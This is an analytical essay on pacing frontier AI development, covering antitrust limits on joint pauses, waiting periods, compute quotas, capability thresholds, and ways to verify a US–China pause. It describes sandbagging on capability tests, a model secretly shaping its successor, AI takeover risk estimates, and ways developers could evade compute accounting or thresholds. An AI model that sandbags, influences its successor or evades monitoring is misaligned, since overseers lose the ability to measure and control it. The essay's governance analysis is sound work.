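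Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the market. A company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who are not bound by federal enforcement decisions.

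Other lawyers are more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He believes the law protects such agreements as ancillary restraints, which are limits that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies chose their words badly and should have announced joint work on safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly distinguishes agreeing to slow down together from funding safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The second approach is legally safer, but it doesn't commit the companies to pausing together.

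A shared safety standard can also hold safety back if companies agree not to exceed it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner engines, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers that agreed on common safeguards would need to leave each company free to go beyond them.

### The dispute over a waiver

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, possibly including antitrust waivers. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of his proposal within hours.

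Current and former officials were sceptical of the exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said existing law already covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who once led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law did not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety, so no exemption was needed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these statements. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

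The two sides were partly talking about different activities. Mondaq's analysis separates sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, which the agencies have long accepted, from coordinating the pace of development or the timing of releases, which is much closer to limiting output. Kanter's reassurance fits information sharing, but a joint pause would coordinate pace or timing, so it could be illegal even though safety cooperation is often legal.

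A lawsuit soon showed how the public debate could create legal risk. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer, OpenAI's response as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was risky. Two days after the essay, Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day a colleague disclosed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint does not claim that the safety concerns are false.

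This complaint gives only one side's case, but it puts developers in an awkward position because plaintiffs can quote the public offers that help each company learn what the others will do. Plaintiffs might also quote plans filed in Mengesha's registry, though a company would have a better defence if the law required it to file them.

Guidance from the antitrust agencies could help even without an exemption. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidelines for collaboration between competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), and the agencies were still working on the guidelines in July. The previous guidelines dated from 2000. In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said it was considering updating its 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks to cover threats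 from AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he offered to meet any frontier developer, but none had yet asked for a meeting. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific proposed arrangement. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or letters of this kind. One warned that weighing safety against competition might conflict with the *Professional Engineers* decision and was beyond the agencies' expertise.

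Existing statutes offer partial protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers some joint research. *Coordinated Pausing* points to Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which can shield companies that cooperate under government direction. The government used Section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic. It looks closer to what a joint pause needs, because the government would be involved from the start.

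The Justice Department's newest AI guidance, issued on 3 December, covers how companies should control their own use of AI and comply with existing law, not joint pauses. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the department does not intend to be a "general regulator" of AI. Even if agencies issued guidance on joint pauses, it would commit only the agencies. Courts might find it persuasive, but consumers and state governments could still sue. A law that required developers to pause would give them much stronger protection, but Felstead considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

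## Waiting periods, compute limits and capability thresholds

Companies that slow down because a law requires each of them to don't need an agreement with one another, which removes most of the antitrust risk. They may not need to communicate either, because each developer could follow the same waiting period, compute limit or capability threshold without knowing what the others are doing. Internet services use a similar device, the rate limit, which caps how many requests each user may send in a minute, whatever other users do. The comparison is loose, because a service counts the requests itself, while a developer's computing happens on machines that outsiders can't see.

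Several detailed versions of pacing appeared in the second half of 2026. They differ so much that Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means. He warns that if nobody works out the mechanisms now, policymakers will later choose a flawed one.

### What a shared clock saves and loses

Under the barrier in the first section, A passes its review in January and waits until September for E. Suppose a law instead makes every developer wait 90 days after its own latest training run. If A finished its run in January, it can start the next one in April, whatever E does. The law doesn't rely on an auditor whose closure would stop everyone, and a bankrupt developer delays nobody. It also binds F, which never joined the pact, if F is within its jurisdiction. Developers don't have to make conditional offers, so the problem of circular offers doesn't arise.

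The drawback is that the clock runs out whether or not the safety work is finished. In the earlier example, reviews took 30 days on average and followed an exponential distribution, so the chance that a given review is unfinished after *t* days is *e*^(−*t*/30). After 60 days that is 13.5%, and the chance that at least one of five developers is still unfinished is

1 − (1 − 0.135)⁵

or about 52%. After 90 days it is 23%. A barrier would have held back all five developers in those cases, whereas a clock holds back none.

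A law can reduce this problem by requiring each developer to complete the waiting period and then pass its own review. E then stays paused until it passes, without delaying A to D. But A to D may pull further ahead during that time, which gives E a reason to rush its review.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei outlined such a law in his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing by capability threshold. Government agencies or licensed firms would test models for dangers related to biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A regulator could block training and internal use as well as release. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. States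 could pass stricter rules. A company that complied with the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next frontier models. Safety work is exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. It starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. No agency has a say in this wait, though Amodei says the company may lengthen it.

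How much a wait slows development depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose the research for the next model takes *R* days with the old model's help, and the new model makes research *s* times as fast. Without a wait, the research takes *R*/*s* days. With a wait of *W* days, the staff work at the old speed for *W* days and do the rest at the new speed, which takes

*W* + (*R* − *W*)/*s*

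days in total. The difference is *W*(1 − 1/*s*), so the delay is always shorter than the wait. The table assumes 120 days of research at the old speed, followed by a 60-day training run.

| Research speed with the new model | Cycle with no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old speed | 140 days | 145 days | 160 days | 170 days |
| Twice the old speed | 120 days | 127 days | 150 days | 165 days |
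| Ten times the old speed | 72 days | 85 days | 126 days | 153 days |

A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by about a fifth in the top row and more than doubles it in the bottom one. The rule slows development only a little while AI help is modest, but a great deal once research is nearly automatic, which is when Amodei wants it to work. METR estimates that AI help nearly doubled Anthropic's pace. One new model supplies only part of that help, so *s* is probably below 2 today, and the 14-day wait adds less than a week to each of Anthropic's cycles.

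The wait also gives researchers time to study the new model. Fourteen days is a clear improvement on the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, which missed behaviour that became apparent only after weeks of wide internal use. But if most staff cannot use the model until the wait ends, rare faults will still be hard to find before then.

Who has to wait depends on what "significantly more capable" means. If the comparison is with a developer's own previous model, every developer waits after each large improvement. If it is with the best model in the industry, only the leader waits, and the others can catch up. A developer could also divide one large improvement into several small ones to avoid the wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A regulator would have to decide which of them, if any,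 started a new waiting period.

The exemption for safety work is another weak point because, as Tech Trenches notes, Anthropic itself decides what qualifies. Research on instruction-following, for example, makes a model both safer and more useful. The company could benefit without cheating by resolving every doubtful case in its own favour.

Some critics find the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts expect the plan to miss the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but can't see how to write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic has one safety framework for California's AI law and another that it actually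 uses.

### Four ways to slow American developers

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more detailed set of four options in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group would introduce them roughly in order, but would use only one of the second and third. It spent less than a week on the options and calls them tentative.

1. Stop all improvement of frontier models for a time, for instance by making companies use all their computing to serve customers.
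2. Require minimum shares of computing for particular uses, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research.
3. Allow AI research to use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. Cap the risk that each company may run, as outside assessors estimate it.

A complete halt to training is the simplest option to enforce. Companies must leave idle any computing power that customers don't need, so none remains for training. They could still prepare for the restart by generating training data beforehand, and their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. The group regards the halt as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

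Requiring companies to devote minimum shares of their computing to customers and published safety research lets them keep earning money while they slow down. If the minimums are 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, at most 5% is left for improving models. A company might try to get around this by selling computing to a customer who uses it to generate training data and sells the data back. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. Auditors with access similar to an employee's would check the shares.

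If companies had to publish the work they did with their safety share, auditors wouldn't need to judge what counts as safety research. A company that used its share to improve its models would pay for the work and then have to give the results to its competitors. But requiring too much openness could make the research less useful, because companies wouldn't test safety methods on their best code if they had to publish it. The group would start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

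To estimate the effect, the group assumes that the shares take effect when companies reach "Automated Coder", the point at which AI has taken over software engineering. It also assumes that the safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of computing would, so the effective share for improving models is 10%. Since these are shares and not amounts, their effect weakens as companies add computing. If a company had used half its computing for research and its total then doubled every year, 10% of the total would equal the old amount after log₂ 5, or about 2.3, years.

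The nine-month rule resembles Amodei's wait but is at least three times as long. In the worked cycle above, a new model gives no help with its successor if the wait is 120 days or more. According to the group's model, the rule would allow faster progress than the minimum shares at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones, when the group thinks time is most valuable. It would also delay the point at which a model could secretly shape its successor, and the public would usually have a model before its developer used it for research. People who doubt that self-improvement will be fast have little reason to object, because the rule would change little if they are right.

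Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The group would like to exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemption if companies abused it.

### A cap on assessed risk

The group considers the fourth option best if governments carry it out well, because slow progress is only a rough substitute for low risk. Several assessors would each estimate a company's risk for a coming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average. A company could then choose how to stay below the limit, for example by using a safer but less efficient design, spending more on monitoring, or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved.

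Its example of a limit is about 1% a month for each company. The group supposes that getting from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It thinks regulation could reduce that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months have a combined risk of

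1 − 0.99⁵⁴

or 42%. But the purpose of the rule is to make those 18 months last longer. If they became 30 months at the same monthly limit, the combined risk would be 60%, so a regulator that wants a 40% total has to lower the monthly limit as the period grows, to about 0.6% in this case. The group expects the risk to be lower early on and higher later, which a single monthly figure doesn't reflect.

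Even 1% is very high by the standards of other industries. The group compares it with the American limit for aircraft, which is a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times that rate.

No assessor has shown that it can estimate such a figure. METR's existing reports on companies give no numerical estimates, and an average can depend heavily on one assessor's opinion. Suppose three assessors estimate the risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 4%. The equally weighted average is 1.5%, which is over the limit. If the company persuades the third assessor to say 2%, the average drops below 0.9% and the company may continue. The group expects companies to pressure assessors in this way. It also warns that a hostile government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder to do with a fixed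 share of computing.

All four options apply only to American companies. The group estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms. On that estimate, national rules could gain at most about a year. The group therefore prefers to move to an international scheme, which it calls Plan A.

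Its members disagree about when strict pacing should begin. They all want it in place by the time of Automated Coder, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some think starting now would clearly be good, while others think it would bring little or no benefit. They agree on piloting milder rules immediately, because a government that has never checked how a company uses its computing power would probably do it badly in an emergency.

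### OpenAI's moving limits

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out a plan based on capability instead of time. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits would rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. The argument for a limit is that people could lose control of even an AI with perfectly human values if they no longer understood it.

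The safeguards for the first threshold would mainly concern monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing. More capable models have become harder to monitor. The standards would apply equally to everyone but allow different technical methods.

The plan extends if-then commitments, which Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes as promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. Three leading developers had published detailed versions by 2024, each with its own thresholds. Under a shared threshold, A may go ahead once it has shown its safeguards, while E has to stop because it hasn't. Nobody waits for E, and the threshold also keeps E from going ahead unsafely, which a waiting period alone doesn't ensure.

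Developers can change a limit for bad reasons as well as good ones. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the thresholds and early-warning tests for its fourth level of risk before it trained a model at the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. By then it had thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Revising a first attempt is reasonable, but Anthropic both made this revision and benefited from it. Somebody other than the developers would need to approve changes to a shared limit.

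Altman and Brockman don't name anyone for this role. They don't specify a value for the first limit, a way to verify compliance, a penalty or a particular role for governments, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Amodei wants the law to decide, while OpenAI relies on standards agreed among developers, which would bring back the antitrust problem.

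### How to tell when a model reaches a threshold

Every threshold needs a measure, and there is no accepted one. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed keeping control of AI partly by capping the rate of progress, but he doesn't know a good way to set the cap, according to thezvi in *Being Against Handoverism*. Cheating on an AI test usually means inflating the score, but a developer close to a threshold would want a low score, so the measure has to be hard to lower artificially.

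Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is the easiest measure to use because a developer knows it before the run begins. It is also the least informative, because better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations. California's AI law uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, but a newer model trained with fewer could be more capable than an older one trained with more.

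A fixed cap on computing loosens over time. If developers halve the computing needed for a given ability every six months, after 18 months a run at the cap can achieve what would once have needed eight times as much computing. A cap also gives developers a reason to find such savings faster, or to divide a large run into smaller ones that each stay within it. Dividing a run would not get around a limit on a company's total research computing, such as the one the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would create.

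OpenAI prefers perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the *i*-th token of a text of *N* tokens a probability of *pᵢ*, the average prediction loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

and the perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. A developer can measure perplexity repeatedly during training, so it could stop a run at the threshold instead of discovering afterwards that the model had passed it.

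Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens, the average loss is 1.2 and the perplexity is 3.3. If the other divides it into 80, the average is 1.5 and the perplexity is 4.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, but both companies would also have to use the same passage. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code, which outsiders can't see.

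Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stop pretraining just short of the threshold and improve the model by other means. It could also leave out training data that resembles the test text, which would make the model look weaker than it is.

The spacing of perplexity thresholds is also a problem. If the loss began to fall four times as fast, models would reach thresholds every three months instead of every year, which might not leave enough time to review the safeguards. There is also no formula for working out how dangerous a model is from its perplexity.

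Direct tests of capability come closest to measuring what matters. The AI Futures Project suggests using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on many benchmarks, and adding some private tests to make it harder to game. But an average can hide a dangerous ability. A model that scores 50 in nine areas and 95 in hacking averages only 54.5. The group therefore suggests focusing the index on risky abilities, particularly automating AI research.

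Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes a separate "tripwire" for each dangerous ability, along with the hardest practical test of that ability. For example, testers might check whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Most tests are much easier, so it is reassuring when a model fails one, but a pass doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. The hard tests are slow and expensive, so Karnofsky would mostly use them to design cheaper ones and as a backstop if capabilities rise quickly.

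A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should reveal any hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the developer's research records for signs of sandbagging.

| Yardstick | When the developer knows it | Main way it misleads | How to stay under the threshold |
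|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better algorithms need less of it | Divide the run, or find savings |
| Perplexity | During training | Misses gains from reasoning techniques | Stop pretraining early and improve the model afterwards |
| Combined capability score | Once there is a model to test | An average hides a single strong ability | Train the model to do badly on the tests |
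| Hard test of one danger | Once there is a model to test, and slowly | Misses dangers nobody thought of | The same |

The most informative measures of danger become available last. A rule could use training compute to decide which runs need watching, perplexity to decide when to interrupt them for tests, and capability tests to decide whether they may continue. To game the whole sequence, a developer would have to get past three measures with different weaknesses.

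### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules that are supposed to restrain them, often to keep out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this, saying it was spreading fear to win regulation that would hurt startups. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the California law it supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that Anthropic had kept advocating regulation despite being accused of capture.

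His November proposals revived the charge. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argues that regulating companies with "armies of lawyers" lets them write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to switch AI off. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times made a similar complaint about the United States after the September essay, accusing it of seeking "regulatory monopolies".

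Exempting smaller companies only partly solves this problem, because a startup would have to meet the rules just as it became a serious competitor. How much that matters depends on the rule. A waiting period requires no staff and no paperwork beyond proof that the company waited, so a newcomer can comply as easily as Anthropic can. Audits, embedded evaluators and risk assessments cost a small company about as much as a large one, so they would burden a newcomer more. Anyone worried about regulatory capture should therefore prefer waiting periods and quotas to rules based on assessed risk, even though the AI Futures Project considers assessed risk the better measure of danger.

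Waiting periods can also favour incumbents. If every developer slows down equally, the leader stays in front for longer and earns more from its position. A rule that made only the leader wait would have the opposite effect. Amodei's critics could therefore test his motives simply by asking whether he wants the law to slow every developer or only the leader.

President Trump would also probably veto any such law, since he opposes binding AI rules. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives in the new Congress, so even if all of them voted for a speed limit, an override would need 11 more votes in the Senate and up to 40 more in the House.

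## Checking that others have stopped, and how long a pause can last

The AI Futures Project estimates that American rules alone could gain at most about a year, so a longer pause has to include China. A barrier between the two countries needs proof that each has stopped. The arrival counter is reliable in a computer because adding to it early brings a processor no advantage, but a country that falsely reports a stop can keep working while its rival waits.

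### Why fault bounds don't settle it

A government that secretly resumes training can choose when to do it, prepare ordinary-looking records and plan around what it roughly knows inspectors will look at. This makes cheating harder to detect than a random hardware fault, such as a processor that corrupts one result in a million regardless of whether anyone is checking or how much the result matters. But the prospect of an inspection may also keep a government from cheating at all, whereas testing a processor reveals a fault that is already there.

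Adding neutral states to reach the *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 participants needed to tolerate *f* liars wouldn't help, because those states would know no more about a Chinese data centre than the Americans do. The bound also takes *f* as given. Hardware faults are usually few, but rivals in a pause all have much the same incentive to lie, so all of them might.

### Counting chips

Most verification proposals start with the chips because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains, large-scale AI development needs a lot of physical equipment, which outsiders can detect, count and restrict more easily than data or algorithms.

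*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes a low-tech way to track AI chips. Each country declares its chips, and foreign inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Alternatively, servers around the world could determine roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals, since a fast reply can't come from far away. This would avoid the visits, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

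Neither method detects undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few factories make the chips and a large training run can be spread over many small sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global chip registry, identity checks on buyers, and a record of every transfer. They compare the system to taxation, where withholding prevents some evasion and auditors look for the rest.

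Smugglers can get large amounts of computing power past existing export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Records, power and network traffic

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are being used for. One method is compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its work, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

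Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The site has 72 million chip-hours a month, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 69 million. If inspectors can account for 95% of the chip-hours, 3.6 million a month remain, and a secret run of that size would take about 19 months. Ten such sites sharing the run could finish it in about two months. Inspectors therefore have to account for chip use across a whole country, and 95% may not be enough.

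Inspectors can verify the register by repeating some of the work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes a system that could be added to existing data centres. Network taps record the traffic between machines. The operator keeps the data and gives inspectors only a signed fingerprint of it, which wouldn't match if anyone altered the data. Inspectors then choose sample tasks, and a secure computer repeats them to check whether the declared program produces the recorded output. If there are 3,000 false entries and inspectors check one task in 1,000 at random, the chance of missing them all is 5%.

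Network taps are much easier to install at the edge of a data centre than inside it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at the edge would cost less than 0.01% of what the data centre costs. Machines inside the data centre exchange far more data, so taps there would probably have to be installed in phases. The engineering firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, describes a field still developing components and pilots.

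Power readings are less intrusive but easier to manipulate. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell training from ordinary use by power alone if a well-funded government was trying to disguise the training. Temporary access to the code would help inspectors learn what each kind of work looks like on their instruments.

They are more hopeful about limiting the network. A group of, say, 128 chips could have fast internal connections and a very slow one to the outside, which would be enough for answering customers but not for large-scale training. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion weights, at four bits each, would take about 14 hours, because the update is 500 gigabytes. The text of an answer is only a few kilobytes. The limit requires no access to the code and only minor changes to existing technology, but it is vulnerable to methods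 like DiLoCo, which are designed to communicate less. If someone compressed the updates another twentyfold, each would take about 40 minutes, and groups that synchronised every few hours would lose little time.

### Evaluators inside the company

None of these measurements can easily show whether staff are using a finished model to write code for its successor, since that looks like any other use of the model, but someone inside the company could see it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information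 such as customer data.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers during internal use and weaknesses in the company's own controls. Such testing would also miss a breach of a pause, because it can't show whether the company has recently restarted a training run.

OpenAI has allowed outside researchers less freedom. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they published only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

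In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). METR's first assessment covers one reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research's six-person team has four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm. These terms may suit a study of one model's behaviour, but during a pause an assessor assigned to one run could easily miss another.

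The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has objected to such ties in an open letter. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution considers the arrangement "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish their commitments.

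The closest precedent for monitoring a joint pause is a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models in the same period. To monitor a pause, an organization like METR would also need the right to alert the other companies immediately if one resumed, since a risk report might appear months too late.

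### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal a project that inspectors don't know exists. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and say they have strong precedents and few technical requirements. The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know about the project. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, independently of the others, a project with 200 people has an 87% chance of being exposed that year, compared with 18% for a project with 20. A state could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. AI will probably also weaken this check, because a secret project will need fewer researchers as models do more of the work.

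| Method | What it observes | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips and inspections | Number and location of chips | Undeclared chips | Ready, given access |
| Records and repeated work | What declared chips did | Undeclared chips, work outside the records | Parts and pilots |
| Power readings | How hard chips are working | Disguised training | Doubtful on their own |
| Network limits | Data entering and leaving a group | Training that communicates very little | Minor changes to existing technology |
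| Embedded evaluators | Code, models and staff decisions | Projects that managers conceal | In use at a few companies |
| Whistleblowers | Anything staff know | Small or very loyal teams | Ready, given legal protection |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also think many agreements would be verifiable, but most of the methods they examined still needed years of development. Until those methods are ready, governments would have to make up for the missing technology by granting inspectors more access.

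### Plan A

The AI Futures Project combined many of these methods in *AI 2040*, a scenario it published in July 2026 and calls Plan A. The scenario is a recommendation written as a story. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the plan's aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040.

In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains how the two countries would check on each other.

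1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, with inspectors from both sides at the factories.
2. They trace existing chips through the makers' customer records. The group estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, which the other side audits. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.
4. Companies continue to train models there, under a capability limit that both countries raise together.
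5. In the mid-2030s both stop raising the limit and use the existing models to work on alignment.

The two countries pass the shared limit many times. The restart depends on confidence that AI systems are aligned, and 2040 is only the group's guess at when that might come.

Money is not the main obstacle to monitoring a pause. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox report in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power that the other had added under it. Each might hold a remote off-switch for the other's data centres, or the data centres might be built in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war.

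The estimate of 98.5% looks optimistic given the figures on smuggling. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, the total is about 2 million, and 1.5% of that is 30,000. So even if China declared all its other chips, inspectors would have to find at least 95% of the smuggled ones, which are the hardest to trace through customer records. Smuggled chips will be a smaller share of the total by 2029 if China's legal supply grows faster than its smuggled supply.

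Better algorithms make any hidden chips more dangerous. Suppose a forbidden run would occupy all of a country's chips for a month. On 1.5% of those chips, the run would take 67 months. If the computing it needs halves every six months, a secret project that started two years later would take about four months on the same chips. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that no such deal could work once anyone can train a dangerous model on university-scale equipment, and that stopping all progress towards that point might take authoritarian measures. The plan therefore aims to finish within a decade or two. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the legal limit on computing whenever a model reached a given ability with less computing, which keeps the rule up to date but doesn't help to find hidden chips.

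### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much time a country would have to react if the other secretly resumed. In his model, the country that is behind, the follower, advances through its own research at speed *a* and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's discoveries. Diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap each month. If the leader halts with a gap of *G*, the follower catches up after

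*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months, assuming that *a* doesn't change.

If a follower starts 100 points behind and at first gains about 17 points a month, 13 from diffusion and the rest from its own research, it would catch up in six months at that pace. But diffusion slows as the gap closes, adding only 6 or 7 points a month once the gap is down to 50 and almost nothing near the end. The follower therefore needs 12 months, twice its original lag.

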